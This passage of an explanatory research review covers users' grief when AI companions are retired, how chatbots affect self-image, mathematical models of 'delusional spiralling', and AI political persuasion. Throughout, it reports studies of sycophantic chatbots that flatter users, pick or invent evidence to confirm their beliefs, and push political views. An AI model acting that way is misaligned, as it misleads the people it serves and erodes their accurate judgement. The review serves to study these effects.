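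*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) collected 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026 and used a smaller OpenAI model to classify them. Among posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% mentioned trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship, 31% mentioned its style and the quality of its replies, and 29% mentioned users' rights. The most common theme overall was how OpenAI had handled the matter.

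Both studies counted what people wrote while campaigning to get a product back, which is not a measure of grief. About 6,000 accounts is also a tiny fraction of ChatGPT's users. But the studies can't show that grief was rare, since someone mourning a chatbot may be too embarrassed to say so in public. OpenAI reported that just 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day before its retirement. With hundreds of millions of users, that would be hundreds of thousands of people, though many may have chosen it for creative work.

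It is also unclear how much warmth users lost. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) points out that nobody had published measurements testing the claim that GPT-4o's successors were colder. Users' sense of loss could be sincere even if the newer models were just as warm, because people can miss a familiar voice when its replacement is equally kind.

Replika users appear to have reacted more intensely to their app's change than people did when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o. De Freitas describes a comparison of Reddit posts in which Replika users expressed more sadness and more often wrote that their companion was entirely gone. In both groups, those who described the AI as an attachment partner were more likely to show signs of poor mental health. This fits the idea that losing a deeper bond is more painful, but people who were already struggling may also have formed deeper bonds.

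Researchers would get better evidence by surveying a broad sample of users before the planned withdrawal of an AI and again in the following months, using standard measures of grief and mental health. Such a study could distinguish between people who recover within days, people who don't, and people who were mainly angry with the company.

Some users try to get their companion back. People were building their own versions of GPT-4o before its February retirement, according to *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). After the companion app Soulmate shut down in 2023, users who thought they could move their companion to another service tried to recreate it there, according to a study by Jaime Banks that Lai summarises. Those who believed it existed only in the app were more likely to mourn it as a death.

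## How does talking to an AI change the way people see themselves?

In short experiments, an agreeable chatbot raised people's opinion of themselves, but a three-week trial found no clear effect. In interviews, some long-term users say AI has made them more confident, while others are no longer sure which of their words are their own. Interviews can't establish whether AI caused either change.

### Four theories of how others shape the self

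The sociologist Charles Horton Cooley argued in 1902 that people see themselves partly as they imagine others see them, which he called the looking-glass self. A person imagines how they appear to someone and how that person judges them, and feels proud or ashamed. An AI that keeps telling a user how thoughtful they are should therefore raise their opinion of themselves, provided they believe that the AI has formed a view of them. The effect should be stronger if the AI remembers past conversations, because praise for how the user handled last month's argument with a sister seems more personal than "great question". It should weaken once the user realises that the AI praises everyone.

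In his self-perception theory, the psychologist Daryl Bem proposed that people who are unsure what they feel or what they are like infer it from their own behaviour, much as an observer would. Someone who has volunteered three weekends in a row may conclude that they are generous, and a person who writes a chatbot a bold account of their career plans may come away thinking of themselves as ambitious. But people also discount behaviour that has an obvious outside cause, so they may not draw that conclusion if the chatbot wrote the plans.

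According to William Swann's self-verification theory, people want others to confirm what they already believe about themselves, even when it is unflattering, because a stable self-view makes life more predictable. In Swann's experiments, people with a low opinion of themselves often preferred a partner who also thought poorly of them. If people come to see themselves as they think others see them, as Charles Cooley argued, praise from an AI should lift such a person's self-image. Under Swann's theory, however, they may dismiss the praise as mistaken.

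The effect of a sycophantic AI also depends on what it affirms. When a user writes that they have always been bad with people, the AI could reassure them or agree. If it agrees, and recalls the remark in later conversations, it may help sustain their low opinion of themselves.

Arthur Aron's self-expansion theory holds that people want to grow by gaining abilities, resources and perspectives, and that in a close relationship they come to treat some of their partner's as their own. Someone who marries a keen mountaineer, for example, may begin to think of themselves as outdoorsy. An AI has a lot of knowledge to share, so people who feel close to one should feel more capable. The theory gives less reason to expect growth from an AI that only affirms, because repeating someone's views adds no new perspective.

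### Feeling above average after a political chat

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) tested how a chatbot's agreement affects people's opinions and self-image. In three experiments, 3,285 people each had a short conversation with a chatbot. *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) describes the designs. In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans talked to GPT-4o. Three groups discussed gun control. The researchers told the chatbot to validate the first group's views and question the second group's, and gave it no special instructions for the third. A control group talked to it about owning cats and dogs.

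*What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) describes an experiment in which participants rated their support for gun control, and how certain they were, before and after talking to a chatbot. The sycophantic chatbot made attitudes 2.68 percentage points more extreme and raised certainty by 4.04 points. The disagreeable chatbot made attitudes 2.28 points less extreme than in the control group. The researchers had expected the chatbot without special instructions to make attitudes more extreme too, but it had no significant effect. The results for the sycophantic chatbot therefore show the effect of a chatbot instructed to agree, and an ordinary one may not agree as much.

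A second experiment, with 1,019 people and GPT-5, extended the test to abortion, immigration and universal healthcare. The third, with 1,183 people and models from three companies, separated two things a sycophantic chatbot does, telling users they are right and supplying facts that support their views. The agreeable version left people with more extreme attitudes than the disagreeable one when the chatbots gave facts, but Iyer reports no difference when they gave none. Validation mainly affected how much people enjoyed the conversation.

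Talking to a sycophantic chatbot also made people more inclined to see themselves as better than average on desirable traits such as intelligence and empathy. This is odd, because a chatbot could learn very little about someone's empathy from a few minutes of talk about gun control. One explanation, based on Cooley's theory, is that people take agreement with their opinion as a compliment to themselves. Bem's theory is less convincing here, because people who had just argued a case might infer that they were clever but would have no obvious reason to infer that they were empathetic.

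Mood could also explain the result. People enjoyed the sycophantic chatbots more, and someone in a good mood may rate themselves more highly on almost anything. In that case, the boost might disappear within hours.

Participants saw the sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased. People can discount a compliment from someone they know to be a flatterer, but if they think the AI is neutral, they lose that defence and its approval should affect them more.

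### Three weeks without a clear boost

Ibrahim and colleagues looked for the same inflation in their trial of sycophantic and neutral chatbots. After three weeks of discussing personal matters, people with the sycophantic version did not rate themselves significantly more favourably against the average person than those with the neutral version did (d = 0.06, p = 0.263). They rated themselves slightly more favourably against people they knew, but again not significantly (d = 0.11, p = 0.080). Their intellectual humility, or willingness to accept that they might be wrong, was no lower (d = 0.01).

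The p-value for the comparison with the average person implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.05 to 0.17, so a small boost is still possible but one of 0.2 or more is unlikely. *Alignment Without Understanding* (2025), a theoretical paper, predicts that repeated flattery leads to overconfidence and unrealistic self-assessment. This result counts against that prediction, at least over three weeks.

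The two sets of results may both be right. An improvement that depends on mood would show up after one conversation but not accumulate. The topics also differed. Winning agreement about immigration may make people feel clever, whereas going over a quarrel or a bad habit reminds them of their failings, however supportive the AI is. The trial's chatbots also kept no memory between conversations, so they could not tell people in the third week how much progress they had made since the first. But memory alone doesn't seem to be enough, because personalisation in Google DeepMind's five-day trial had no measurable effect on self-efficacy, a person's belief in their own ability. Cooley's theory suggests that lasting memory combined with strong affirmation would matter most, but neither trial tested the two together.

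The evidence is clearer that AI changes how people judge a particular action. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people who discussed a conflict from their own lives with a sycophantic AI rated themselves about one point more in the right than those whose AI was critical. The gap was about two points when participants read a single reply to an imagined dispute. As with willingness to apologise, some of this gap may come from the critical AI lowering people's ratings. Deciding that one was right to miss a friend's wedding is also very different from deciding that one is a good friend. Under Bem's theory, the first might lead to the second, since a person who remembers doing nothing wrong in many disputes may conclude that they are fair-minded.

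### Taking credit for the AI's work

People can also overrate themselves when an AI helps them with a task, even if it doesn't flatter them. Psychologists have long reported that those who do worst on a test tend to overestimate themselves the most, a pattern called the Dunning–Kruger effect. Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* describes a study in which this pattern disappeared when people used ChatGPT. Participants at all levels overestimated how well they had done, and those who considered themselves more knowledgeable about AI were the most overconfident. The researchers had expected these people to judge their own performance better, according to Live Science's *The more that people use AI*.

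If people judged themselves as Bem's theory describes, they should have given the AI some of the credit and rated their own performance more modestly, but they evidently didn't do this enough. Self-expansion theory fits better because it predicts that people will count a partner's abilities as their own. However, these participants were estimating how well they did on particular tasks with ChatGPT, which is different from how capable they felt in general. In the deactivation experiment by Zhao and colleagues, giving up AI led people to feel more competent later.

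### What users say has changed

For *Interpersonalized Affordances*, Eom and Renner (2026) interviewed 20 people who had used AI companions for four months to five years. Several said that the AI had affirmed or strengthened their sense of who they were. One said that describing their feelings about identity and ethics to the AI had sharpened their views. This resembles self-perception more than flattery, because the person learned from what they had written. Another felt more confident and wanted company more, but couldn't say whether this came from the AI's constant affirmation or from working through psychological problems with it.

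That participant identified the main difficulty with this evidence, which is that even people who notice their confidence growing can't tell which part of the experience caused it, or whether it would have grown anyway. Eom and Renner acknowledge that their interviews can't establish psychological effects. They also recruited only from Reddit communities about AI companions, which may include few people who found a companion useless or harmful.

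The 26 people interviewed for *From Content to Strategy*, aged 19 to 30 and mostly Chinese, used AI mainly for advice on how to handle friends, partners and relatives. Most said the advice had been good for them, and some felt they had absorbed it. One woman noticed that the AI usually showed empathy, explained why it understood, and then made a suggestion. She began to use a similar approach herself, acknowledging the other person's good intentions before giving her own view.

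A few people were more troubled. One woman who considered herself a poor communicator said she sounded like a good one with AI, then asked, "is that really me?" She wondered whether she would keep the skill if she stopped using AI, and whether people would accept her without it. Another participant worried about losing what made them distinctive, because anyone could ask the same AI and end up handling problems the same way.

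Her doubt is the discounting that Bem described. She could see herself communicating well, but the AI was an obvious outside cause, so she could learn little about her own ability from the good conversations. She could find out by no longer using it, as one of the companion users had done. After six months of analysing social situations with a chatbot every day, this person realised that they could do it alone and deleted the chat. In *From Content to Strategy*, the people who thought AI had improved their relationships tended to use it less over time. Some said they had learned what they needed, though others were cutting back because they feared depending on it.

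Many of those seeking advice turned to AI for an honest opinion. They complained that friends and family always took their side, and they regarded AI as a neutral third party. But Cheng and colleagues found that AI models affirm people's actions more often than other people do, and participants in the political experiments mistook agreement for a lack of bias. Some users may therefore be checking their self-image against a source that flatters them more than their friends would. However, these interviewees also described AI suggesting that a parent or partner had meant well, so it did not always take their side.

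Both studies rely entirely on interviews. They are good evidence of what can happen to a person's self-image, but not of how often it happens or whether AI caused it.

### Whose words are they?

The worry about sounding like someone else is easier to study when an AI rewrites a person's account of their life. In *Rewriting the Self*, Yang, Yessenbayev and colleagues (2026) asked 28 people, nearly all of them graduate students, to write about a recent stressful experience. GPT-4o then rewrote each account using cognitive reframing, a therapy technique that replaces harsh interpretations with more balanced ones. The rewrites stayed in the first person, so participants read a kinder version of their story that was supposed to be in their own voice.

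On average, participants rated the new version 0.61 points closer to the person they wanted to be, on a five-point scale. But they rated it less true to who they were now (down 1.29 points) and less their own (down 1.93), as might be expected of a text written by a machine. Negative feelings also fell by 0.61 points, though without a comparison group, some of that fall might have come from pausing and rereading.

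Participants' comments show that the same kind of text could help one person and hurt another. One felt that reading it aloud was like making a promise to act. Another said that its positivity made "my dark side seem even darker". A third objected that the AI had smoothed over "all the jagged parts" of her story, which she had wanted to keep. Swann's theory predicts such objections, because a flattering description that contradicts someone's view of themselves may only remind them of the difference.

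Yang and colleagues found that people understood the rewritten text in different ways. Some saw it as a clearer reflection of their own thoughts and found its suggestions easier to accept. Others saw another version of themselves in it, which could be motivating or alienating. Still others read it as advice from an outsider and judged it as they would a person's advice.

The same problem matters more in college application essays, because teenagers write them while still working out who they are. *AI-Mediated Self* (2026), a review of research on AI and the self, describes a study by Fitzsimons and colleagues of American adolescents who wrote such essays with a language model. Those essays were less personally meaningful than the ones they wrote alone, and represented them less well. The students still thought the AI's essays were better, which made them less confident in their own abilities.

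### Feeling that an AI is part of oneself

According to self-expansion theory, some users should come to feel that the AI is part of them. In *Self-Expansion Through AI*, Sahandi and Banks (2026) looked for this feeling in an existing survey of 467 people in the UK and US who used AI socially. Three quarters of them had named a general-purpose assistant as their companion. Participants showed how they felt about their companion by choosing one of seven pairs of circles, which ranged from little or no overlap to almost complete overlap.

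The researchers used latent profile analysis, a statistical method that groups people with similar patterns of answers, and settled on five groups. The table gives each group's average scores on scales from 1 to 7.

| Group | Share of users | Overlap between self and AI | Drawn by usefulness | Believes the AI can feel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objectified-utilitarian | 8.3% | 1.0 | 4.6 | 1.1 |
| Disengaged-utilitarian | 27.2% | 2.3 | 5.4 | 1.7 |
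| Neutral-utilitarian | 22.2% | 3.4 | 5.2 | 3.4 |
| Intimate-casual | 35.9% | 4.6 | 6.2 | 3.4 |
| Intimate-bonded | 6.5% | 5.7 | 7.0 | 3.9 |

The users who felt the most overlap between themselves and the AI were also the most drawn by its usefulness, which suggests that people can treat an AI as both a tool and a companion. Sahandi and Banks interpret this as self-expansion, in which company and practical help both add to the self. They also note that no group's average belief that the AI could feel was above the midpoint of the scale. If they are right, people can make an AI part of themselves without being convinced that it has a mind. That fits poorly with a strict version of the looking-glass theory, in which people respond to what another mind thinks of them.

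The survey can't show that anyone's self-concept changed, because it questioned people only once, not before and after they started using the AI. The overlapping circles are also a common measure of closeness, and the five-day Google DeepMind trial used a similar set of pictures for that purpose. A high score may therefore mean only that someone feels close to their chatbot.

The intimate-bonded group, about 30 people, gave nearly the highest possible answers on several scales, so some of them may tend to agree with any survey statement. But the group scored only in the middle on belief that the AI has feelings, which suggests that this tendency doesn't fully explain the high scores.

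### Mirrors, future selves and clones

*AI-Mediated Self* covers 102 papers published between 2013 and July 2025 and sorts them by four roles AI can play in relation to a person's self, with many papers falling under more than one. As a tool, AI helps with a task without becoming part of the person's identity (69 papers). As a partner, it creates something with the person or contributes to their development (88). As a mirror, it reflects the person's feelings and memories back to them (54). As an extension or clone, it speaks or acts for them (24).

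These counts reflect how researchers have designed and discussed AI, not how common each relationship is among users. One person did most of the coding, and the team did not measure agreement between independent coders. The categories are still useful because they separate risks. For example, a mirror can distort how people see themselves, and a clone can also change how others see them.

The review describes a case of the first risk in which children received AI-generated portraits that got their age or gender wrong. Some were upset, and some blamed themselves for the error. Adults may be more sceptical of a wrong portrait, but a written personality description is harder to check. In the 1940s the psychologist Bertram Forer gave every student in a class the same vague personality description, and most thought it fitted them well. An AI with a long memory could write a much more specific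 description, but people would still be poor judges of its accuracy. Their feeling that the AI understands them is therefore weak evidence that it does.

Simulated future selves are meant to help people think about who they could become. In a study by Jeon and colleagues that the review discusses, participants saw letters from a future self as representing themselves, but often saw chat-based agents as friends or counsellors. The form of the simulation may therefore affect whether people relate its message to their own identity or treat it as someone else's advice.

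Clones can also show people the lives they didn't choose. Huang and colleagues explored this with simulated versions of participants who had made different choices. Some participants feared that seeing these lives would make them regret their own choices or blame themselves more. Theories about flattery don't cover this risk, because a clone can damage someone's self-image simply by seeming to have done better.

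Lei and colleagues asked people to consider AI versions of themselves that would continue after their death. Participants debated whether to leave out painful traits and who should control later updates. They also feared that the simulation would become less like the person it represented. Participants were reacting to an idea, so the study doesn't show how living alongside an AI clone would affect someone's self-concept.

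## How can an agreeable AI make people surer of a false belief?

After one short conversation with a sycophantic chatbot, people in the political experiments held more extreme attitudes and felt more certain of them. In two mathematical models from 2026, a chatbot that agrees too readily can mislead even someone who weighs every piece of evidence correctly, if that person thinks the chatbot chose the evidence impartially. The people in the experiments therefore need not have been gullible or engaged in wishful thinking. Experiments support parts of this explanation, but in the broadest one, AI advice moved people away from their initial inclination.

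### Sound reasoning from a wrong assumption

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, simulated conversations between a chatbot and a user who is unsure about a yes-or-no question. Their example is whether vaccines are safe or dangerous, and in the simulation they are safe. Each round has four steps:

1. The user voices an opinion, which depends on how sure they are. Someone who is 70% confident that vaccines are dangerous says so in about 70% of rounds.
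2. The chatbot looks up two pieces of evidence, such as a headline about a new study and another about a child's reaction to a flu jab.
3. The chatbot reports one of them.
4. The user revises their belief, and the next round begins.

A sycophantic chatbot gives whichever report best supports the opinion the user has just voiced, whatever that opinion is, whereas an impartial one picks a headline at random and reports it accurately. The sycophantic chatbot may even invent the report.

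The user revises their belief by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for how far new evidence should change a rational person's mind:

*new odds = old odds × (chance of this report if the belief is true ÷ chance of it if the belief is false)*

In the simulations, each report has a 3/5 chance of being alarming if vaccines are dangerous and a 2/5 chance if they are safe. An alarming report therefore multiplies the odds that vaccines are dangerous by 1.5, and a reassuring one divides them by 1.5. The table shows how belief changes for someone who starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that vaccines are dangerous.

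| Alarming reports minus reassuring ones | Odds that vaccines are dangerous | Confidence that they are dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 1.5 to 1 | 60% |
| 3 | 3.4 to 1 | 77% |
| 6 | 11 to 1 | 92% |
| 12 | 130 to 1 | 99% |

Each report is weak evidence, but a surplus of twelve is enough to take someone from complete uncertainty to 99% confidence.

If the reports were a random sample, twelve more alarming reports than reassuring ones would be a good reason to worry. The user's only mistake is to treat the reports as random when the chatbot picked them to match what the user had said. A chatbot that always agrees provides no information about whether vaccines are safe, because it would have produced a report supporting the user's view either way.

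The mistake also reinforces itself. After one alarming report, the user is 60% sure that vaccines are dangerous, so they are more likely to say so in the next round and get another alarming report. The user's final belief may therefore depend on an opening remark that could have expressed either view.

### How often simulated users spiral

Chandra and colleagues varied the share of a chatbot's replies that were sycophantic from 0% to 100%, and ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level. They counted a "catastrophic" delusional spiral whenever a user became at least 99% confident that vaccines were dangerous. This happened in almost no conversations with an impartial chatbot, but in half of those with a fully sycophantic one. The other half of users could become just as confident of the truth, but only because they happened to lean that way early on.

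Even when only 10% of replies were sycophantic, a larger share of simulated users spiralled than with an impartial chatbot. In *The Sycophancy Externality*, Konigsberg (2026) repeated the simulation with 50 rounds instead of 100 and found that 44.5% of users spiralled when 80% of replies were sycophantic.

Invented evidence alone doesn't explain these results. Chandra and colleagues also tested a chatbot that made up reports at random, regardless of the user's opinion. It caused some spirals too, but fewer than the sycophantic chatbot at every level.

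These percentages describe simulated users, not the public. The settings were chosen because they seemed plausible, and it is hard to place real chatbots on the same scale of sycophancy. The researchers cite tests that put the rate at 50% to 70% for leading models. But *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) reports that in the same tests, models abandoned a correct answer for a wrong one in only 14.7% of cases. The simulation offers a mechanism, and it is useful to ask which remedies would stop it.

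### Why true facts can still mislead

Stopping a chatbot from making things up may only partly solve the problem. Chandra and colleagues tested a chatbot that reported only true evidence but chose whichever piece suited the user. Users spiralled less often, but they still did so more often as the chatbot became more sycophantic.

Under the paper's settings, each round has two pieces of evidence, and each has a 2/5 chance of being alarming even when vaccines are safe. At least one is therefore alarming in 64% of rounds. A fully sycophantic chatbot will give a user who says that vaccines are dangerous a true but alarming fact 64% of the time, compared with 40% for an impartial one.

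This chatbot is much less harmful to someone who is still undecided. A user who says that vaccines are safe hears an alarming fact only when both pieces are alarming, which happens 16% of the time. At 50% confidence, the two cases average out to 40%, the same as with an impartial chatbot. But once someone is more than about 71% sure of the false belief, most of what they hear supports it. Someone who starts at 50% will pass that threshold after hearing three more alarming reports than reassuring ones.

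### How much a warning helps in theory

Another remedy is to tell users that chatbots can be sycophantic. In the model, a warned user estimates both whether vaccines are safe and how often the chatbot flatters them. If the chatbot's reports keep matching what the user has just said, the user concludes that it is unreliable and gives its reports less weight.

Warning users works very well in the simulations. In Konigsberg's version, fewer than 0.2% of warned users spiralled at any level of sycophancy. Chandra and colleagues emphasise that some risk remains, because warned users still spiralled more often than with an impartial chatbot when between 10% and 50% of replies were sycophantic. Above 50%, the flattery was so obvious that users quickly stopped trusting it. Combining the two remedies did not remove the risk either, because a flattering chatbot that sticks to true facts is harder to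 detect than one that invents them.

Chandra and colleagues compare this to a result in economics, in which a prosecutor who chooses what evidence to gather can win more convictions even from a judge who knows exactly what the prosecutor is doing. But if such a judge, or a warned user, understands the source correctly and reasons perfectly, they should be wrong in only about one in a hundred of the cases in which they are 99% sure.

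The paper's title, which refers to "ideal Bayesians", is therefore a little misleading. Many users spiral when they reason perfectly from a false assumption about the chatbot, but few do when they understand it accurately. How worried we should be depends largely on which group real people resemble.

### Confidence without knowledge

Batista and Griffiths reach a similar conclusion with a model that allows more than two possible answers. In it, a user who has seen some evidence tells a chatbot which explanation they favour. The chatbot then produces examples of what the user would expect to see if that explanation were true, and the user treats them as new evidence about the world.

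Suppose that 100 people have seen the same evidence, and that 60 favour explanation A while 40 favour B. The first group gets examples typical of A and the second gets examples typical of B. After many rounds, about 60 people are almost certain of A and about 40 are almost certain of B. Batista and Griffiths prove the general result:

*average belief after the conversation = average belief before it*

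Nearly everyone in the group is more confident, yet the group has learned nothing. The split would be the same whether A, B or neither were true, because the examples didn't depend on the truth. If the examples came from the world instead, people would converge on the right explanation, provided it was among those they were considering.

### A number game

To test this prediction on people, Batista and Griffiths adapted a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason introduced in 1960. They showed 557 participants the numbers 2, 4 and 6 and asked them to work out the rule behind them. Many people guess something like "numbers that go up by two", but the rule was only that all three numbers were even.

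Participants told a chatbot running on GPT-5.1 what they thought the rule was and how confident they were. It then showed them another sequence and they answered again, for three rounds in all. Every version of the chatbot was meant to give sequences that fitted the real rule, but the researchers varied how it chose them. If someone had guessed "up by two", the sequence 8, 10, 12 would confirm the guess and 2, 8, 14 would contradict it.

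| How the chatbot chose examples | Found the rule | Average change in confidence (0–100 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Examples that contradicted the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Examples that confirmed the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instructions on choosing examples | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The last row is the most worrying because nobody had told that chatbot to agree. Its users did about as badly as those whose chatbot was set up to confirm their guesses, and they also became more confident. People who saw random examples were five times as likely to find the rule. Most of them still failed, but they realised they didn't know the answer.

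The evidence that confirmation itself kept people from finding the rule is weaker than the fivefold gap suggests. In the fairest test of this, 8.4% of people shown confirming examples found the rule, against 14.1% of those shown contradicting ones, and the difference was not statistically significant. Random sequences may have worked better partly because they were more varied. The effect on confidence is much clearer. People became more confident when shown confirming examples and much less confident when shown contradicting ones.

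A fifth version of the chatbot enthusiastically praised participants' thinking but had no instructions about examples. Among its users, 11.8% found the rule, so the praise did not make them do worse than users of the default chatbot. In the earlier political experiments, agreeable chatbots also made attitudes more extreme than disagreeable ones did only when the chatbots supplied facts. The choice of evidence therefore seems to matter more than praise.

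The puzzle suits the theory unusually well because the opening sequence leads people to guess too narrow a rule, and participants, unlike those in Wason's original, could not propose their own sequences to test their guess. They also had no stake in the answer. People who ask a chatbot about their health or their marriage care much more about the answer, but they can usually consult someone else.

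### Do people notice that they are being flattered?

In the model of Chandra and colleagues, the unwarned user never becomes suspicious, even after the chatbot has agreed with them fifty times. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) found that real people can also be surprisingly slow to recognise a bad adviser. Participants answered difficult questions about subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI. Depending on the condition, the AI argued for the correct answer every time, half the time or never.

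When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they followed the reliable AI 67% of the time and the consistently wrong one 21%. Without that feedback, they followed the consistently wrong AI 48% of the time and the reliable one no more often (38%). Trust usually started high and fell only when people saw evidence of mistakes.

These AIs argued for answers that the researchers had assigned, whether or not the participant agreed, so the study didn't test sycophancy. Five conversations is also a small number. But the result supports the assumption that people don't work out how reliable an AI is just by talking to it. For many personal beliefs, such as whether a colleague is hostile, nobody ever tells them the correct answer.

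People also make much less use of warnings than the simulated users do. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict from their lives with a sycophantic chatbot. Some saw a banner throughout the conversation warning that the chatbot might validate them even when they were wrong. The warning made people trust the chatbot slightly less (d = −0.18 for trust in its morals) and see it as less objective (d = −0.11). It did not reliably change how much they thought they were in the right (d = −0.08, 95% confidence interval −0.19 to 0.03) or how willing they were to make amends.

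The interval is consistent with a small benefit from the warning, but not with the near-complete protection seen in the simulations. Simulated users who suspect flattery recalculate the value of every report, whereas a real person can agree that the chatbot is a flatterer and still feel that it was right about their sister. People who were warned also felt just as understood by the chatbot, and Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that this feeling may be how sycophancy influences them.

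### What happens when people have other sources?

Neither model includes friends, newspapers or doctors. Random, truthful reports from elsewhere would tend to move the user in the vaccine example back towards the truth, although people who are already convinced may stop listening.

*Teacher Knows It Best* (Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti, 2026) simulates a social network of chatbot users who influence their neighbours. Without intervention, the network as a whole settled on the false belief. It recovered when the researchers turned a small number of very well-connected people into "teachers", who gradually learned the truth and passed it on. But the recovery is partly built into the equations. Teachers ignore everyone else's opinion and their conviction grows without limit, so they are bound to persuade the others eventually. The model is more informative about how quickly that happens,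 and it doesn't show that real networks contain such people.

Social contact can also spread a chatbot's influence to other people. Konigsberg had each simulated user talk to a chatbot and then to a friend who took what the user said at face value. When 80% of the chatbot's replies were sycophantic, the friend ended up 9.8 percentage points less confident of the truth than if the user had talked to an impartial chatbot. When the user had been warned about sycophancy, the friend was still 9.4 points less confident. Konigsberg concludes that vigilance protects users but not the people they talk to.

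That conclusion depends on the comparison with an impartial chatbot, whose users usually learn the truth and pass it on. A warned user who sensibly ignores a flatterer learns very little and so has little to pass on. Most of the 9.4 points probably reflects the friend missing out on knowledge rather than picking up a false belief.

### Would an outlandish belief grow in the same way?

The user in the vaccine example starts out undecided, but people are rarely undecided about outlandish ideas. Someone who gives a false claim a 1% chance would need 23 more supporting reports than opposing ones to become 99% sure of it. At first, they would also voice the correct opinion in 99 rounds out of 100, so a sycophantic chatbot would mostly reinforce the truth. Chandra and colleagues acknowledge that spirals become rarer when users start closer to the truth. Their model is better at explaining how an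 existing suspicion grows stronger than how someone comes to suspect something strange.

The simulated chatbot also finds new evidence in every round, whereas a real one may restate the same argument in different words. A perfect reasoner would count that argument once, but a person might feel more convinced each time. This difference may make the real risk higher than the simulated one.

*The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) provides some direct evidence for the feedback loop. It fitted statistical models to real chat logs in which users had expressed delusions. A model in which user and chatbot influenced each other fitted the logs significantly better than one without the chatbot's influence on the user. Because the study only used logs from these users, it can't show how often the same feedback loop develops in ordinary conversations.

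### When AI advice pulls people back

The strongest evidence on the other side comes from an experiment in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026). In it, 1,510 Americans each did ten tasks from a set of 30, such as dividing money with a stranger, choosing investments or estimating a tax bill. For each task, participants said which way they were leaning, then either decided at once or first discussed the task with a chatbot for up to four minutes.

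The chatbot was clearly sycophantic. On average, 62% of the points it raised supported the view the participant already leaned towards. Anyone who just counted arguments for and against, as the unwarned user does in the vaccine example, would have moved further towards that view.

Instead, the chatbot brought people's choices closer together. The gap between the average choices of people who leaned one way and people who leaned the other shrank by 0.22 standard deviations, or about a fifth of its original size. The estimated gap shrank in 25 of the 30 tasks, and the effect was no weaker for moral questions than for others. In tasks with a correct answer, people also moved 0.12 standard deviations closer to it. Of 249 experts whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82% predicted that the chatbot would push people further apart.

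The most likely explanation is that some arguments influence people more than others. People have usually already thought of the reasons for their own view, so hearing them again adds little, but a good objection may be new to them. Even an agreeable chatbot raised a fair number of objections. In the vaccine model, by contrast, every report counts as new information and has equal weight.

Sycophancy still had an effect. When Conlon and Schwardmann told the chatbot to make people feel confident in their leaning, 77% of the considerations it raised supported that leaning, and the moderating effect almost disappeared. This version increased people's certainty more than the ordinary one did, but apparently improved their accuracy less. Batista and Griffiths would predict this pattern, although people's choices still did not move further apart than they had with no chatbot.

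The ordinary chatbot in this experiment was about as sycophantic as other chatbots. When the researchers sent the same opening messages to 54 other models, all of them favoured the user's leaning, though most did so slightly less strongly than it did. Participants who used AI at least once a week moved further from their initial leaning than other participants, so regular use did not seem to make people more susceptible.

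These results are reassuring for someone who asks an AI for a second opinion on a savings plan, but less so for someone who returns to the same belief every night. Most of the tasks had little to do with participants' identity or relationships, and each side sent only four or five messages per conversation. Even in the vaccine model, five supportive reports in a row would raise an undecided person's confidence only to 88%, so an experiment this short could not have produced the spiral that Chandra and colleagues describe.

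## Can conversations with AI change political and moral views?

A chatbot that argues against its user's views can change their mind slightly. In two large experiments, conversations that averaged under ten minutes shifted political opinions by about 2 to 10 points on a 100-point scale, and at least a third of the shift remained a month later. In the larger experiment, the AI persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information, and using personal details about them added little to the effect.

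### Changing voters' minds

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues had more than 2,300 Americans talk to a model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 presidential election. Participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia. The researchers told the model to be respectful, keep to the facts and tailor its arguments to each person's stated political preferences. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that support for the model's candidate was 2 to 3 points higher after three rounds of messages. About a third of the effect remained a month later.

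People who had opposed the candidate moved the most. *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that the pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris, roughly four times the average effect of political adverts tested in 2016 and 2020. David Rand, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that it was "not a huge effect". Both descriptions are fair, because adverts do very little. A 3.9-point shift in how much people prefer a candidate doesn't mean that 3.9% of them would change their vote.

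The team ran a similar experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, and the shifts reached double figures. Most Americans had probably made up their minds about Trump long before the experiment, but far fewer would have had a settled view on psychedelics.

### Why facts persuade more than technique

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested what makes some chatbots more persuasive than others. In three experiments, 76,977 UK adults rated their agreement with a political statement, talked to one of 19 models told to argue for one side, and rated the statement again. The conversations moved ratings an average of 9.4 points towards the model's side, compared with people who had no persuasive conversation. That is much larger than the effect on US voters, probably because most of the 707 issues were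 policies on which people's opinions were less fixed.

The researchers could then compare how much each change to the AI added.

| Change to the AI | Added effect (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Having a conversation instead of showing a 200-word message | 2.9 to 3.6 |
| Using a second model to choose the most persuasive replies (open-source models) | 2.3 |
| Telling the model to concentrate on facts and evidence | 2.3 |
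| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
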